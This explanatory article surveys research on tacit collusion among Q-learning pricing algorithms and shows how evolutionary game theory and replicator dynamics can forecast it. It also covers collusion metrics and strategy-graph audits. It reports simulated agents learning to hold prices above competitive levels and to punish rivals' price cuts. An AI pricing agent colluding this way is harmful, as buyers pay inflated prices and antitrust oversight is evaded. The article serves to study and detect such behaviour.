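# Predicting collusion among learning AI agents with evolutionary dynamics

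## Learning agents, tacit collusion and evolutionary models

Tacit collusion occurs when prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement or communication between sellers. It can arise when two competing sellers each leave pricing to a program that learns by trial and error, setting a price, recording the profit and adjusting, even if the programs exchange no messages and are not told to cooperate. Evolutionary game theory, which began as a way to model mathematically how the mix of types in a biological population changes, supplies equations that can help predict when tacit collusion will happen.

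In the much-cited *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs compete in simulated markets. The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for cases where the programs also punish price cuts. A broader definition considers only prices, since buyers pay the higher price whether or not the programs punish price cuts.

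The law treats a cartel differently from tacit collusion, even when software runs the cartel. In a 2016 case, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to keep to the agreement. According to the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), such conduct is unambiguously illegal. UK law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" (coordination that falls short of an agreement), but there may be neither when two programs have separately learned to set high prices. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) describes collusion among pricing algorithms as most likely legal under current antitrust law. Even so, the CMA can open a market investigation, which does not require it to show that the businesses reached any understanding.

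There is therefore a case for detecting collusion before anyone deploys the software. Calvano and colleagues note that nothing guarantees in advance that several learners will converge; one can check only afterwards. Simulation is possible, but their programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, and results change with details of the design. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) collect examples in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*. In one group's simulations, collusion disappeared once the programs experimented enough, and in another's it depended on how the programs updated their estimates. Bichler and colleagues found no comprehensive theory of when learning programs collude. An equation for the learning process can show which parameter a result depends on and roughly at what value the result reverses, though it does not replace simulation.

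### Pricing as a prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a stage game is one round of competition, defined by its players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. Sellers who compete day after day play the same stage game repeatedly. In Bertrand competition, the standard model of pricing, all sellers set their prices simultaneously, and each earns its margin over cost per unit times the number of units it sells.

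A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A strategy may be random, assigning a probability to each action. If two sellers offer identical goods at identical cost and every buyer goes to the cheaper one, a seller who charges more than cost can lose the whole market to a rival who charges slightly less, so the equilibrium price equals cost. If the products differ and some buyers prefer one of them, the equilibrium price is above cost but below the monopoly price. Studies of algorithmic collusion take this equilibrium of the stage game as the competitive level.

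Much of the theory simplifies further, to just two prices. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) shows that a choice between the monopoly price and the competitive price has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in which individual and joint interest conflict. The usual letters for its payoffs are T (the temptation to undercut a rival who prices high), R (the reward when both price high), P (the punishment when both price low) and S (the "sucker's" payoff for pricing high against a low-priced rival), with T > R > P > S. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, work with these numbers:

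| Own profit | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Price high | R = 8 | S = −3 |
| Price low | T = 9 | P = −1 |

A seller earns more by pricing low, whatever its rival does. It earns 9 instead of 8 if the rival prices high, and −1 instead of −3 if the rival prices low. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both sellers to price low, which leaves each 9 worse off than if both had priced high.

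If sellers are patient and can react to earlier rounds, a repeated game has many more equilibria. Some of these have high prices, because rivals can punish a seller in later rounds for undercutting them. Programs with no record of earlier rounds cannot punish undercutting in this way, so high prices among them are more puzzling, but they do occur.

### Q-learning and exploration

Most of the research on algorithmic collusion uses Q-learning, a learning rule that keeps an estimated value for each action and moves it towards the rewards received. (Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that real sellers use it much. Its attraction for researchers is that a few parameters describe it completely.) In the notation of Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, a survey of the field, an agent in situation $s$ that takes action $a$, receives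 reward $r$ and arrives in situation $s'$ makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right].$$

The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent has just experienced and its old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the update removes. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much future rewards count. The agent uses its best current estimate of those rewards.

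A pricing program with no memory faces only one situation, so $s$ drops out. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the program's current estimates are 60 for the high price and 55 for the low one. If the program and its rival both price high and the program earns a profit of 8, the target is 8 + 0.9 × 60 = 62, and the estimate for the high price rises from 60 to 60.2. The estimate for the low price stays at 55, even if it is out of date. A program with one round of memory works in the same way but keeps separate estimates for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round (both high, both low, or one of each in either order). Meylahn and Schäfer study this set-up.

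An agent that always took the best-looking action might never discover a better one, so the designer adds some exploration. Two rules are common:

- Under epsilon-greedy exploration the agent takes the best-looking action, except for a small share ε of moves that it makes at random. With two prices and ε = 0.1, the better-looking price gets 95% of the moves and the other gets 5%, whether the estimates differ by 1 or by a thousandth.
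- Under Boltzmann exploration the size of the gap counts. The agent chooses action $i$ with probability $p_i = e^{Q_i/\tau} / \sum_j e^{Q_j/\tau}$, where τ is the temperature. If one estimate exceeds the other by 1, the better-looking price gets about 73% of the moves at τ = 1, only about 52% at τ = 10, and more than 99.99% at τ = 0.1.

Boltzmann probabilities change smoothly with the estimates, while epsilon-greedy probabilities jump when one estimate overtakes the other. The two rules therefore need different mathematics and can lead to different prices.

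Q-learning is proven to find the best policy for a single agent in an unchanging environment, provided the agent tries every action in every state often enough and its learning rate shrinks. This guarantee doesn't hold for two learners facing each other, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) describe the difficulty as one of estimation, since a memoryless Q-learner assigns values only to its own actions, while its profit also depends on the rival's.

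### The replicator equation

Now set learning aside and imagine a large population of sellers, each of a fixed type, who meet in random pairs. Let $x_i$ be the share of type $i$, $f_i(x)$ the average payoff of that type against the current population, and $\bar f(x)$ the average payoff of the whole population. The replicator equation is

$$\dot x_i = x_i\left[f_i(x) - \bar f(x)\right],$$

where the dot means rate of change over time. In words, a type that earns more than the average gains share, a type that earns less loses share, and the speed is proportional both to the difference and to how common the type already is. Nothing has to breed for this to hold. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) gives an interpretation by imitation: an agent picks another at random and, if the other earns more, switches to its strategy at a rate proportional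 to the difference in payoff.

Suppose 90% of sellers price high, using the prices from the table. High-price sellers earn 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−3) = 6.9 on average, low-price sellers earn 8.0, and the population average is 7.01. The high-price share therefore shrinks at a rate of 0.9 × (6.9 − 7.01), or about −0.1. For any share $x$ of high-price sellers, the equation is $\dot x = -x(1-x)(2-x)$, which is negative for $0 < x < 1$.

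A rest point is a state at which the population stops changing. This population has two, "everyone low" and "everyone high". The second is a rest point because the equation only enlarges or shrinks types that are already present, and a population of high-price sellers has no low-price type to grow. If a few undercutters enter, the population moves away from "everyone high" and never returns. A rest point is stable if small disturbances like this one die out, and here only "everyone low" is stable.

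Some games have more than one stable rest point. In the stag hunt, two hunters who both go after a stag get 4 each, a hunter who tries it alone gets 1, and a hunter who settles for hare gets 3 regardless. Stag hunters do better than hare hunters only if more than two thirds of the population hunts stag. Above that share, stag hunting spreads until everyone does it, and below it, hare hunting does. A population at exactly two thirds stays there, but the slightest change moves it towards one end or the other, so this third rest point is unstable. The range of starting shares that leads to a stable rest point is called its basin of attraction. The all-hare basin is twice as long as the all-stag basin, so a population that starts at a random share ends up at the worse outcome, all hare, two times in three.

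Games with many strategies rarely allow such a simple calculation, so researchers estimate the sizes of the basins by simulation instead. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), for instance, runs the replicator equation from 1,000 random starting mixtures to estimate the probability of reaching each group of equilibria.

In some games, the state also never settles. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the players' strategies cycle forever under the replicator equation. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that such a cycle is easy to mistake for a finished training run, since the average reward can stay flat while the behaviour keeps cycling.

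### One agent as a population

Evolutionary models can describe a pair of pricing programs because a program that charges the high price with probability 0.9 has the same mathematical description as a population in which 90% of the members always charge it. The program's probabilities correspond to population shares, and its rewards correspond to fitness. Learning shifts probability towards actions with rewards above the program's average, much as selection shifts a population towards types with above-average fitness. Two programs then correspond to two populations in which members of each interact only with members of the other, and the state of the market is a pair of numbers, each seller's probability of charging the high price.

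In 1997 the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved that, in the limit of small steps, one very simple learning rule follows the replicator equation exactly. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) lists the further simplifications, including very little experimentation, under which Q-learning leads to the same equation.

Those simplifications can make a forecast wrong. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plain replicator equation leads both sellers to the low price if each starts by charging both prices at least some of the time. But when Banchio and Mantegazza simulated memoryless epsilon-greedy Q-learners in a game of this type, the programs cooperated most of the time whenever joint cooperation was attractive enough. The plain equation leaves out the estimates that determine the probabilities, including estimates that are out of date.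 A usable forecast therefore has to start from the equation for the learning rule in question.

Even a correct forecast of the final price can miss a period of high prices beforehand, which would matter to buyers. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues analyse programs that follow their own profit gradient and are certain to reach the competitive price eventually. Sellers who choose how fast their programs learn may still prefer a slow one, because the decline from high prices is profitable. In the example with the payoffs above, where both sellers start with a 0.9 probability of pricing high, a seller whose rival learns at rate 1 does best by learning at a rate of about 0.91.

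### The steps of a forecast

1. Choose the outcome to predict and a measure for it. It might be the final price, the profit above the competitive level, or the share of time that the agents spend pricing high.
2. Derive the dynamics, meaning the differential equation that the learning rule follows when its steps are small and frequent. Boltzmann and epsilon-greedy exploration need separate derivations, and memory enlarges the set of strategies that the equation has to cover.
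3. Find the rest points and work out which of them are stable.
4. If several are stable, estimate which one the agents will reach, from the sizes of the basins and from the effect of continuing random exploration.
5. Run the actual learning programs to see whether they do what the equation predicts, and then ask whether the simulated market resembles a real one closely enough for the result to carry over.

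Nobody can write down a short update rule for agents built on large language models, as they can for Q-learning, so the second step has to start from an empirical payoff table instead. The researcher has each type of agent play every other type, records the average payoffs, and feeds them into the evolutionary model.

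## Choosing what to forecast and how to measure it

"Will these programs collude?" can mean whether prices will end up above the competitive level, how far above, how soon, for how much of the time, or whether the programs have learned to punish price cuts. The same pair of programs may count as colluding by one of these measures but not by another.

The definition of collusion also determines what evidence a forecaster needs. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) quotes the broad definition from Abada and colleagues, under which learning algorithms collude if they produce an outcome above the competitive level without human design. Anyone who knows the profits can apply it. Calvano and colleagues' narrower definition requires knowing what each program would do after a price cut, which the price history doesn't show if nobody has cut prices.

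### The collusion index

The usual measure of how far sellers have got towards full collusion is the collusion index,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ the profit in the competitive equilibrium and $\pi^M$ the profit when all sellers charge the monopoly price. Suppose a seller would earn 0.22 under competition and 0.34 under monopoly pricing, and actually earns 0.31. The index is (0.31 − 0.22) / (0.34 − 0.22) = 0.09 / 0.12 = 0.75, so the sellers have captured three quarters of the extra profit available from full collusion.

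The index measures profit, and prices need not rise in the same proportion. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, calculate that in a standard simulated market, prices halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels give an index of 0.70. This is because profit rises steeply as prices first move above the competitive level, then flattens out near the monopoly price.

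Small index values can also be an artefact, because simulated sellers usually choose from a short list of prices that may not include the exact competitive price. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, sellers score about −0.02 if they pick the nearest listed price below the competitive one and about 0.12 if they pick the nearest one above it, so an index of 0.1 in that market is not evidence of collusion.

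A forecast should cover the distribution of the index as well as its mean. A mean of 0.5 over many runs could come from sellers who earn profits halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels in every run, or from full collusion in half the runs and competition in the rest.

### The benchmark experiment

In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, two sellers with a cost of 1 per unit set their prices simultaneously in every period. Their products differ somewhat, and seller 1 sells

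$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}.$$

The 2 stands for the quality of the products, the 0.25 for how different they seem to buyers, and the 1 in the denominator for the option of buying neither. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The programs choose from 15 equally spaced prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price.

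Each program remembers the prices of the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It keeps 15 estimates for each, or 3,375 in total. Exploration is epsilon-greedy and fades over time, with $\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$. In the main version, the learning rate is 0.15, the discount factor is 0.95 and β is 0.000004. At that β, a program makes 67% of its moves at random after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. Random moves alone update each estimate about 20 times.

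Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions. They treated learning as complete once, for both programs, the price with the highest estimated value in each of the 225 situations had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions met this criterion, taking from about 400,000 periods to several million, depending on the amount of exploration.

The average index was 0.85, and it stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which exploration fades. Individual sessions varied more than these averages show. In 28% of sessions both sellers settled on the same constant price, in 37% they settled on different constant prices, and in the rest prices cycled, usually over two periods. About half the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, and the others came close. On average over all sessions, a program earned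 only 0.2% less profit than it would have with the best response to its rival. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and to 0.56 with four.

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers overrode one program's price for a single period after learning was complete. They made it charge the price that would earn the most against its rival's current price, then handed control back. The rival cut its own price in the next period. For example, a rival charging 1.78 dropped its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

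The most telling result came after small price cuts, when both programs went below the price that the researchers had imposed. This is what one would expect of a punishment. A system that was only drifting back to its resting point would not move further away first.

Calvano and colleagues also tested cases where punishment could not support high prices. Programs with no memory earned barely more than the price list alone would explain. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, the index dropped to 0.16. But removing memory does not always prevent cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza found that memoryless programs did cooperate, which the two researchers attribute to correlation between the programs' estimates.

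### When sellers take turns

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same moment. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) let two Q-learners take turns setting prices, with each program reacting only to its rival's current price. The sellers offered identical goods at zero cost and chose among seven prices between 0 and 1. In 667 of 1,000 runs, the programs ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, and in 241 of those they earned the full monopoly profit. When Klein forced one program to cut its price in these 241 runs, prices spiralled down and returned to the monopoly level after a few periods, and that program lost money overall.

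With 25 prices to choose from, the programs almost never reached an equilibrium. They undercut each other in small steps until one of them, always the same one, jumped back to a high price and the cycle began again. Average profits still stayed above the competitive benchmark. The longer price list therefore almost eliminated collusion if the definition requires an equilibrium, but collusion persisted if it is defined by outcome.

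Klein's market also shows how much the index depends on the benchmark. When sellers take turns, pricing at cost is no longer the obvious competitive outcome, so Klein uses a competitive price cycle in which each seller earns about 0.061 per period, compared with a monopoly profit of 0.125 each. A seller who earns 0.10 has an index of 0.61 on this benchmark, but 0.80 if the benchmark is pricing at cost.

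### Genuine and spurious collusion

High prices can also arise because the programs have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which sellers chose quantities instead of prices. Programs with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than programs with both, which punishment can't explain.

*Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls high prices "spurious" when they arise in markets where collusion is impossible by design or cannot be an equilibrium. In genuine collusion, by contrast, the programs have learned strategies that hold prices up. Researchers disagree about which of the two the simulations mostly produce. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Abada and Lambin, 2023), programs trading stored electricity from batteries quickly arrived at decisions that looked collusive. Abada and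 Lambin argue that imperfect exploration, rather than any sophistication in the algorithms, could be the cause.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that this can happen. Their programs remember the previous round, use Boltzmann exploration up to a deadline, and from then on always take the best-looking price. All sellers will charge the high price forever if two conditions hold for every program at the deadline:

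- The high price has the highest estimate, both after the round that has just ended and after a round in which everyone priced high.
- After a round in which everyone priced high, the estimate for any other price is no greater than the true value of charging the high price forever, which is the profit per round divided by one minus the discount factor.

Both conditions are about what the programs have estimated. Undercutting may in fact be very profitable.

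Suppose two pricing programs each choose between a high and a low price. All their estimates are zero, and both have just priced low. If both price high, each earns 8, but a program that undercuts the other earns 9. They explore for two rounds, and since all the relevant estimates are equal, each program picks either price with probability one half. With probability 1 in 16, both pick the high price both times. At a learning rate of 0.1, each program then has an estimate of 0.8 for pricing high after a round of high prices, and still 0 for undercutting. Exploration is over, so neither program ever undercuts or learns that doing so earns 9.

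Chica and colleagues extend this reasoning to exploration of any length and any number of sellers and prices, and obtain a lower bound on the probability of such a lock-in. The bound is very loose because it counts only the path on which both sellers happen to price high in every round of exploration. For two sellers with 15 prices, it is at most about 1 in 50,000. It shows that lock-in can happen, but not how often. The same argument applies to the competitive price if that price yields a profit, so too little exploration can also leave programs stuck in competition.

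Naive collusion, where each program charges the high price whatever happened in the previous round, is one of the strategies that can hold a high price in the model. It is generally not an equilibrium, since a rival could undercut it forever at no risk. If one program were forced to cut its price, the others would not respond, so an investigator looking for punishment would find none.

The two explanations seem to fit different programs. A program that explores only briefly may never update its starting estimate for undercutting. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, the starting value accounts for only about 3% of a typical estimate by the end, and the programs respond to price cuts in a way that makes the cuts unprofitable. A failure to try undercutting is unlikely to explain that result. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*,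 also argue that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Chica and colleagues accept that after long exploration their second condition reflects learned punishment. But Calvano and colleagues' result may not hold for programs that explore less, and sellers have reason to limit exploration because it costs them money.

The distinction affects how long high prices would last after a change of rival. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found in simulations that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones, and they conclude that better algorithms might reduce the problem in some situations. Programs that already respond almost optimally to each other and punish price cuts leave a new rival much less to exploit.

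### Looking for punishment in the learned strategies

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose a strategy graph, which lets an investigator examine a program's response to every possible situation at once instead of forcing one price cut at a time. They freeze both programs after training and draw a dot for each possible pair of prices in the last period. From each dot they draw one arrow to the pair of prices the programs would choose next if neither explored. Following the arrows from any dot eventually leads to an attractor, a price pair or cycle of pairs that repeats forever.

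With three prices per seller, there are nine dots. In a simple competitive equilibrium, all nine arrows point directly to the pair "both low". In a simple collusive equilibrium, seven of the nine lead first to a punishment state, where both prices are low, and only from there to the collusive prices. The punishment state is therefore a bottleneck, and few arrows enter the attractor directly.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn turned such differences into measures, using all 101 Nash equilibria of the three-price game. They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners in a version of Calvano and colleagues' market with 15 prices. To get competitive outcomes as well as collusive ones they varied the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.95, because at 0.95 no run ended at competitive profits. The correlations with the collusion index were as follows:

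| Measure | What it counts | 101 equilibria | 1,800 trained pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | Routes that pass through the busiest state outside the attractor | +0.94 | +0.67 |
| Attractor in-degree | Arrows that enter the attractor directly, per attractor state | −0.83 | −0.67 |
| Average path length | Steps needed to reach the attractor | +0.87 | +0.57 |
| Basin fraction | Share of all states in the largest connected part of the graph | +0.83 | +0.14 |
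| Number of attractors | Separate long-run outcomes | −0.75 | −0.13 |

The first three measures track the index fairly well in trained programs, and the last two hardly do. Pooling all the discount factors hides some variation. At a discount factor of 0.1, where hardly any pair colluded, none of the measures correlated strongly with the index. At 0.95, the correlation for betweenness was 0.73, and even the number of attractors reached −0.51, while path length fell to 0.24. The correlations for betweenness and in-degree also kept their signs when Eschenbaum and Meylahn switched to a different version of Q-learning.

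An authority could calculate these measures without knowing demand, costs or the competitive price, but the graph doesn't show how high prices are. Under naive collusion, every arrow points straight at the high price, so the graph has the same shape as the simple competitive one. The measures also miss grim-trigger strategies, under which a single price cut ends cooperation for good, because the collusive state then sits in a small separate part of the graph. False alarms are possible too. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired up programs from different training runs, the average index fell to 0.14, but the graphs still contained sizeable bottlenecks. They recommend the measures as a first screen, to show where closer economic analysis is worthwhile.

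### Chance, share of time and time of onset

After settling the definition and the measure, a forecaster still has to choose what to predict. Three targets are common, and they can give different results. For example, the programs of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues have no chance of ending in collusion, but they may charge high prices profitably for a long time before prices fall.

**The chance of ending in collusion** is a suitable measure for programs that stop exploring and settle. Estimating it takes many independent runs, each continued until the strategies stop changing, with starting estimates drawn as a real seller would set them. Klein found 667 collusive equilibria in 1,000 runs, which puts the chance at 67%, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. The choice of threshold matters far more than sampling error, since the same runs give 24% if only full monopoly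 profit in equilibrium counts. In an evolutionary model, the corresponding quantity is the probability of starting in the basin of attraction of a collusive outcome.

**The share of time spent colluding** is the better target when programs never stop exploring, because there is no final outcome. Prices may stay high for a long time, collapse after a few unlucky experiments and later recover. The forecaster has to measure the share in runs long enough to contain many such switches, at the level of exploration the sellers will use. Starting some runs from high prices and others from low ones helps check the length. If their shares still differ at the end, the runs were too short. The forecaster also has to average over whole price cycles, because otherwise a single one of Klein's cycles would count as collusion at the top and competition at the bottom.

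Measuring **the time until collusion starts** requires the whole path of profits and a benchmark that allows for exploration. Early in Calvano and colleagues' sessions, the index was already well above zero because prices chosen at random are on average higher than competitive ones. They therefore compared profits with those of hypothetical sellers who explore equally often and otherwise charge the competitive price. Relative to this benchmark, profits began to rise long before learning was complete, though only modestly at first. Chica and colleagues define the starting point differently, as the moment when lock-in becomes certain. This happens when the estimated value of the high price exceeds that of every alternative by more than the remaining exploration could undo, and the estimates for undercutting are low enough to stay below the value of permanent collusion. Someone with access to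 the estimates could detect this moment before exploration ends.

Leaving out runs in which collusion has not started by the end of the simulation makes collusion look faster than it is, so it is safer to report the share of all runs in which it has started by each date. The forecaster must also convert periods into calendar time. In the middle of Calvano and colleagues' parameter range, convergence takes an average of 850,000 periods, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion* objects that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective.

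## Deriving the dynamics of Boltzmann Q-learning

The continuous-time limit of memoryless Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration is the replicator equation plus an exploration term. Researchers derived it in two stages, starting with a learning rule that keeps no value estimates.

### Cross learning

Under Cross learning, a rule from 1973, an agent stores only its probability of taking each action. After taking an action and receiving a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, it moves that action's probability a fraction $r$ of the way towards 1 and reduces every other probability by the same fraction.

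Suppose a program charges a high or a low price with probability 0.5 each, and that the high price currently earns 0.4 and the low price 0.6. The probability of pricing high rises to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 after a high price and falls to 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2 after a low one. The average of the two is 0.45, so the expected change is −0.05. The high price earns 0.1 less than the program's average of 0.5, so the replicator equation also gives a change of 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05.

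This is no coincidence. For any number of actions with probabilities $x_i$ and average rewards $r_i$, the expected change under Cross learning is

$$x_i(1-x_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j\neq i} x_j r_j\, x_i = x_i\Big[r_i - \sum_k x_k r_k\Big],$$

which is the right-hand side of the replicator equation. A single update can be far from this average, but many small updates add up to something close to it. Cross learning is the simple rule from the first section for which Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved convergence to the replicator equation. Tuyls and Nowé (2005), in *Evolutionary game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning*, credit them with the first mathematical link between the two fields. When Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners with steps scaled down to a thousandth, the paths followed the equation closely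 in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and matching pennies.

As Garrido-Merchán states the theorem, convergence holds over any fixed stretch of time. This limits its use for forecasting, because it doesn't establish where a real program ends up. *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games* (Bauer, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) points out that Cross learners quickly leave the predicted path in rock-paper-scissors. In that game, the equation predicts that players circle the equilibrium, and nothing pulls them back onto their orbit after a chance deviation.

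### From value updates to probabilities

A Q-learner stores estimates instead of probabilities, so deriving its equation takes a few more steps. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, and Karl Tuyls and co-authors in 2003 derived equations of the same form. The derivation here mostly follows Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*.

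**The value update.** A memoryless program that takes action $i$ and receives $r_i$ makes the update

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma M - Q_i\right],$$

where $M$ is the highest of its current estimates.

**The continuous-time limit.** Let the steps become small and frequent, and suppose that in each short interval the program updates every estimate, using the average reward $r_i$ of each action against the rival's current probabilities. Then

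$$\dot Q_i = \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma M - Q_i\right].$$

**Differentiating the Boltzmann rule.** The program chooses action $i$ with probability $x_i = e^{Q_i/\tau}/\sum_k e^{Q_k/\tau}$. Differentiating with respect to time gives

$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\dot Q_i - \sum_k x_k \dot Q_k\Big].$$

An action gains probability when its estimate rises faster than the average estimate. When we substitute the expression for $\dot Q_i$, the term $\gamma M$ cancels because it is the same for every action. Leaving it out from the start, as Kianercy and Galstyan do, therefore doesn't change the dynamics. It also follows that the discount factor $\gamma$, which measures a memoryless program's patience, has no effect on its prices in this model.

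**Eliminating the estimates.** What remains still contains $Q_i - \sum_k x_k Q_k$. Dividing one Boltzmann probability by another shows that $Q_i - Q_k = \tau \ln(x_i/x_k)$, so the probabilities can replace the estimates:

$$\dot x_i = \frac{\alpha x_i}{\tau}\Big[r_i - \sum_k x_k r_k\Big] - \alpha x_i \sum_k x_k \ln\frac{x_i}{x_k}.$$

**Rescaling time.** Measuring time in units of $\tau/\alpha$ rounds removes the learning rate:

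$$\dot x_i = x_i\Big[r_i - \sum_k x_k r_k\Big] - \tau x_i \sum_k x_k \ln\frac{x_i}{x_k}.$$

With two agents, each has its own equation of this kind, and the rewards $r_i$ in one agent's equation depend on the other agent's probabilities. The learning rate sets how fast both agents' probabilities change but does not affect the rest points.

### Selection and exploration

The first term, selection, is the plain replicator equation. The second, exploration, pushes the agent towards choosing all actions with equal probability, where the term is zero. Its strength is proportional to the temperature. If an agent takes one of two actions 90% of the time, exploration lowers that probability at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.2, times the temperature.

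For very rare actions, the second term always outweighs the first. As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, while the difference in rewards stays finite. A Boltzmann learner therefore never stops playing an action completely. At any positive temperature, two learners can no longer settle in a state where both always price high.

The exploration term comes from the $-Q_i$ in the value update, which makes old rewards fade. In Sato and Crutchfield's version, each agent keeps a running total of past rewards for each action, which decays at a chosen rate. When that rate is zero, the exploration term vanishes. The differences between the agent's totals would then keep growing, and its choices would become less and less random.

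At a rest point inside the range, where every action has a positive probability, the two terms balance, which gives

$$x_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{r_k/\tau}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann rule again, with true average rewards in place of estimates. Economists call such a state a quantal response equilibrium and use it to describe people who make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. It approaches a Nash equilibrium as the temperature goes to zero.

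### Equal update speeds

The derivation assumes that all estimates move towards their targets equally fast. Ordinary Q-learning violates this assumption because it updates only the estimate for the action just taken. If a program prices high 12% of the time, its estimate for the high price gets about one update for every seven updates to the other estimate.

Hu, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games*, identify a second loss of information with the same cause. The equation tracks only probabilities, which depend on the difference between an agent's two estimates, not on their level. Suppose one agent has estimates of 5 and 4 and another has estimates of 1 and 0. At temperature 1, both choose the first action 73% of the time. If both then take that action and receive 3, with a learning rate of 0.1, the first agent lowers its estimate to 4.8 and its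 probability of choosing the action falls to 69%. The second agent raises its estimate to 1.2 and its probability rises to 77%. If each agent had updated both of its estimates, the levels would have cancelled out. In simulations of large populations, Hu and colleagues found that the equation predicted the course of ordinary Q-learning inaccurately, and for one population with varied starting estimates it predicted a completely different outcome.

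There are three ways to make the assumption true:

- The program can play many rounds between updates and then update every estimate with the average reward for that action. Sato and Crutchfield assume this when they take learning to be much slower than interaction.
- It can work out what the other actions would have earned. A seller that observes its rival's price and knows the demand curve can do this.
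- It can take larger steps for rarer actions. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls introduced in 2010, divides the learning rate by the probability of the chosen action. An action with probability $x_i$ then receives steps of size $\alpha/x_i$ in a share $x_i$ of rounds, so every estimate moves at the average speed $\alpha$.

The third method is noisy. At a learning rate of 0.05, the step size is 0.42 for an action that the agent takes 12% of the time, so a single reward can shift the action's estimate almost halfway to the new target. If the action's probability falls below the learning rate, the step size exceeds 1 and the estimate overshoots. The algorithm therefore caps the adjustment, so the estimates for very rare actions still change more slowly than the equation assumes. Garrido-Merchán lists the equation as a theorem for frequency-adjusted Q-learning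 and as an approximation for the plain version, but Bauer and colleagues object that the papers behind frequency-adjusted Q-learning assume that it converges to the equation without proving it. The match is plausible for small learning rates, but a forecaster should check it by simulation.

### Rest points with two actions

With two actions, one number per agent is enough. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which the first and second agent take action 1. Let $b$ be the amount by which action 1 out-earns action 2 for the first agent if the other agent never takes action 1, and $a + b$ the same amount if the other always does. The equation for the first agent becomes

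$$\dot x = x(1-x)\left[a y + b - \tau \ln\frac{x}{1-x}\right],$$

and inside the range it comes to rest where

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{a y + b}{\tau}.$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of action 1, which is zero when the action's probability is 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. The rest point depends only on the ratio of payoffs to temperature, so a temperature of 1 cannot be interpreted without knowing the payoffs. Doubling every profit has the same effect on the rest point as halving the temperature.

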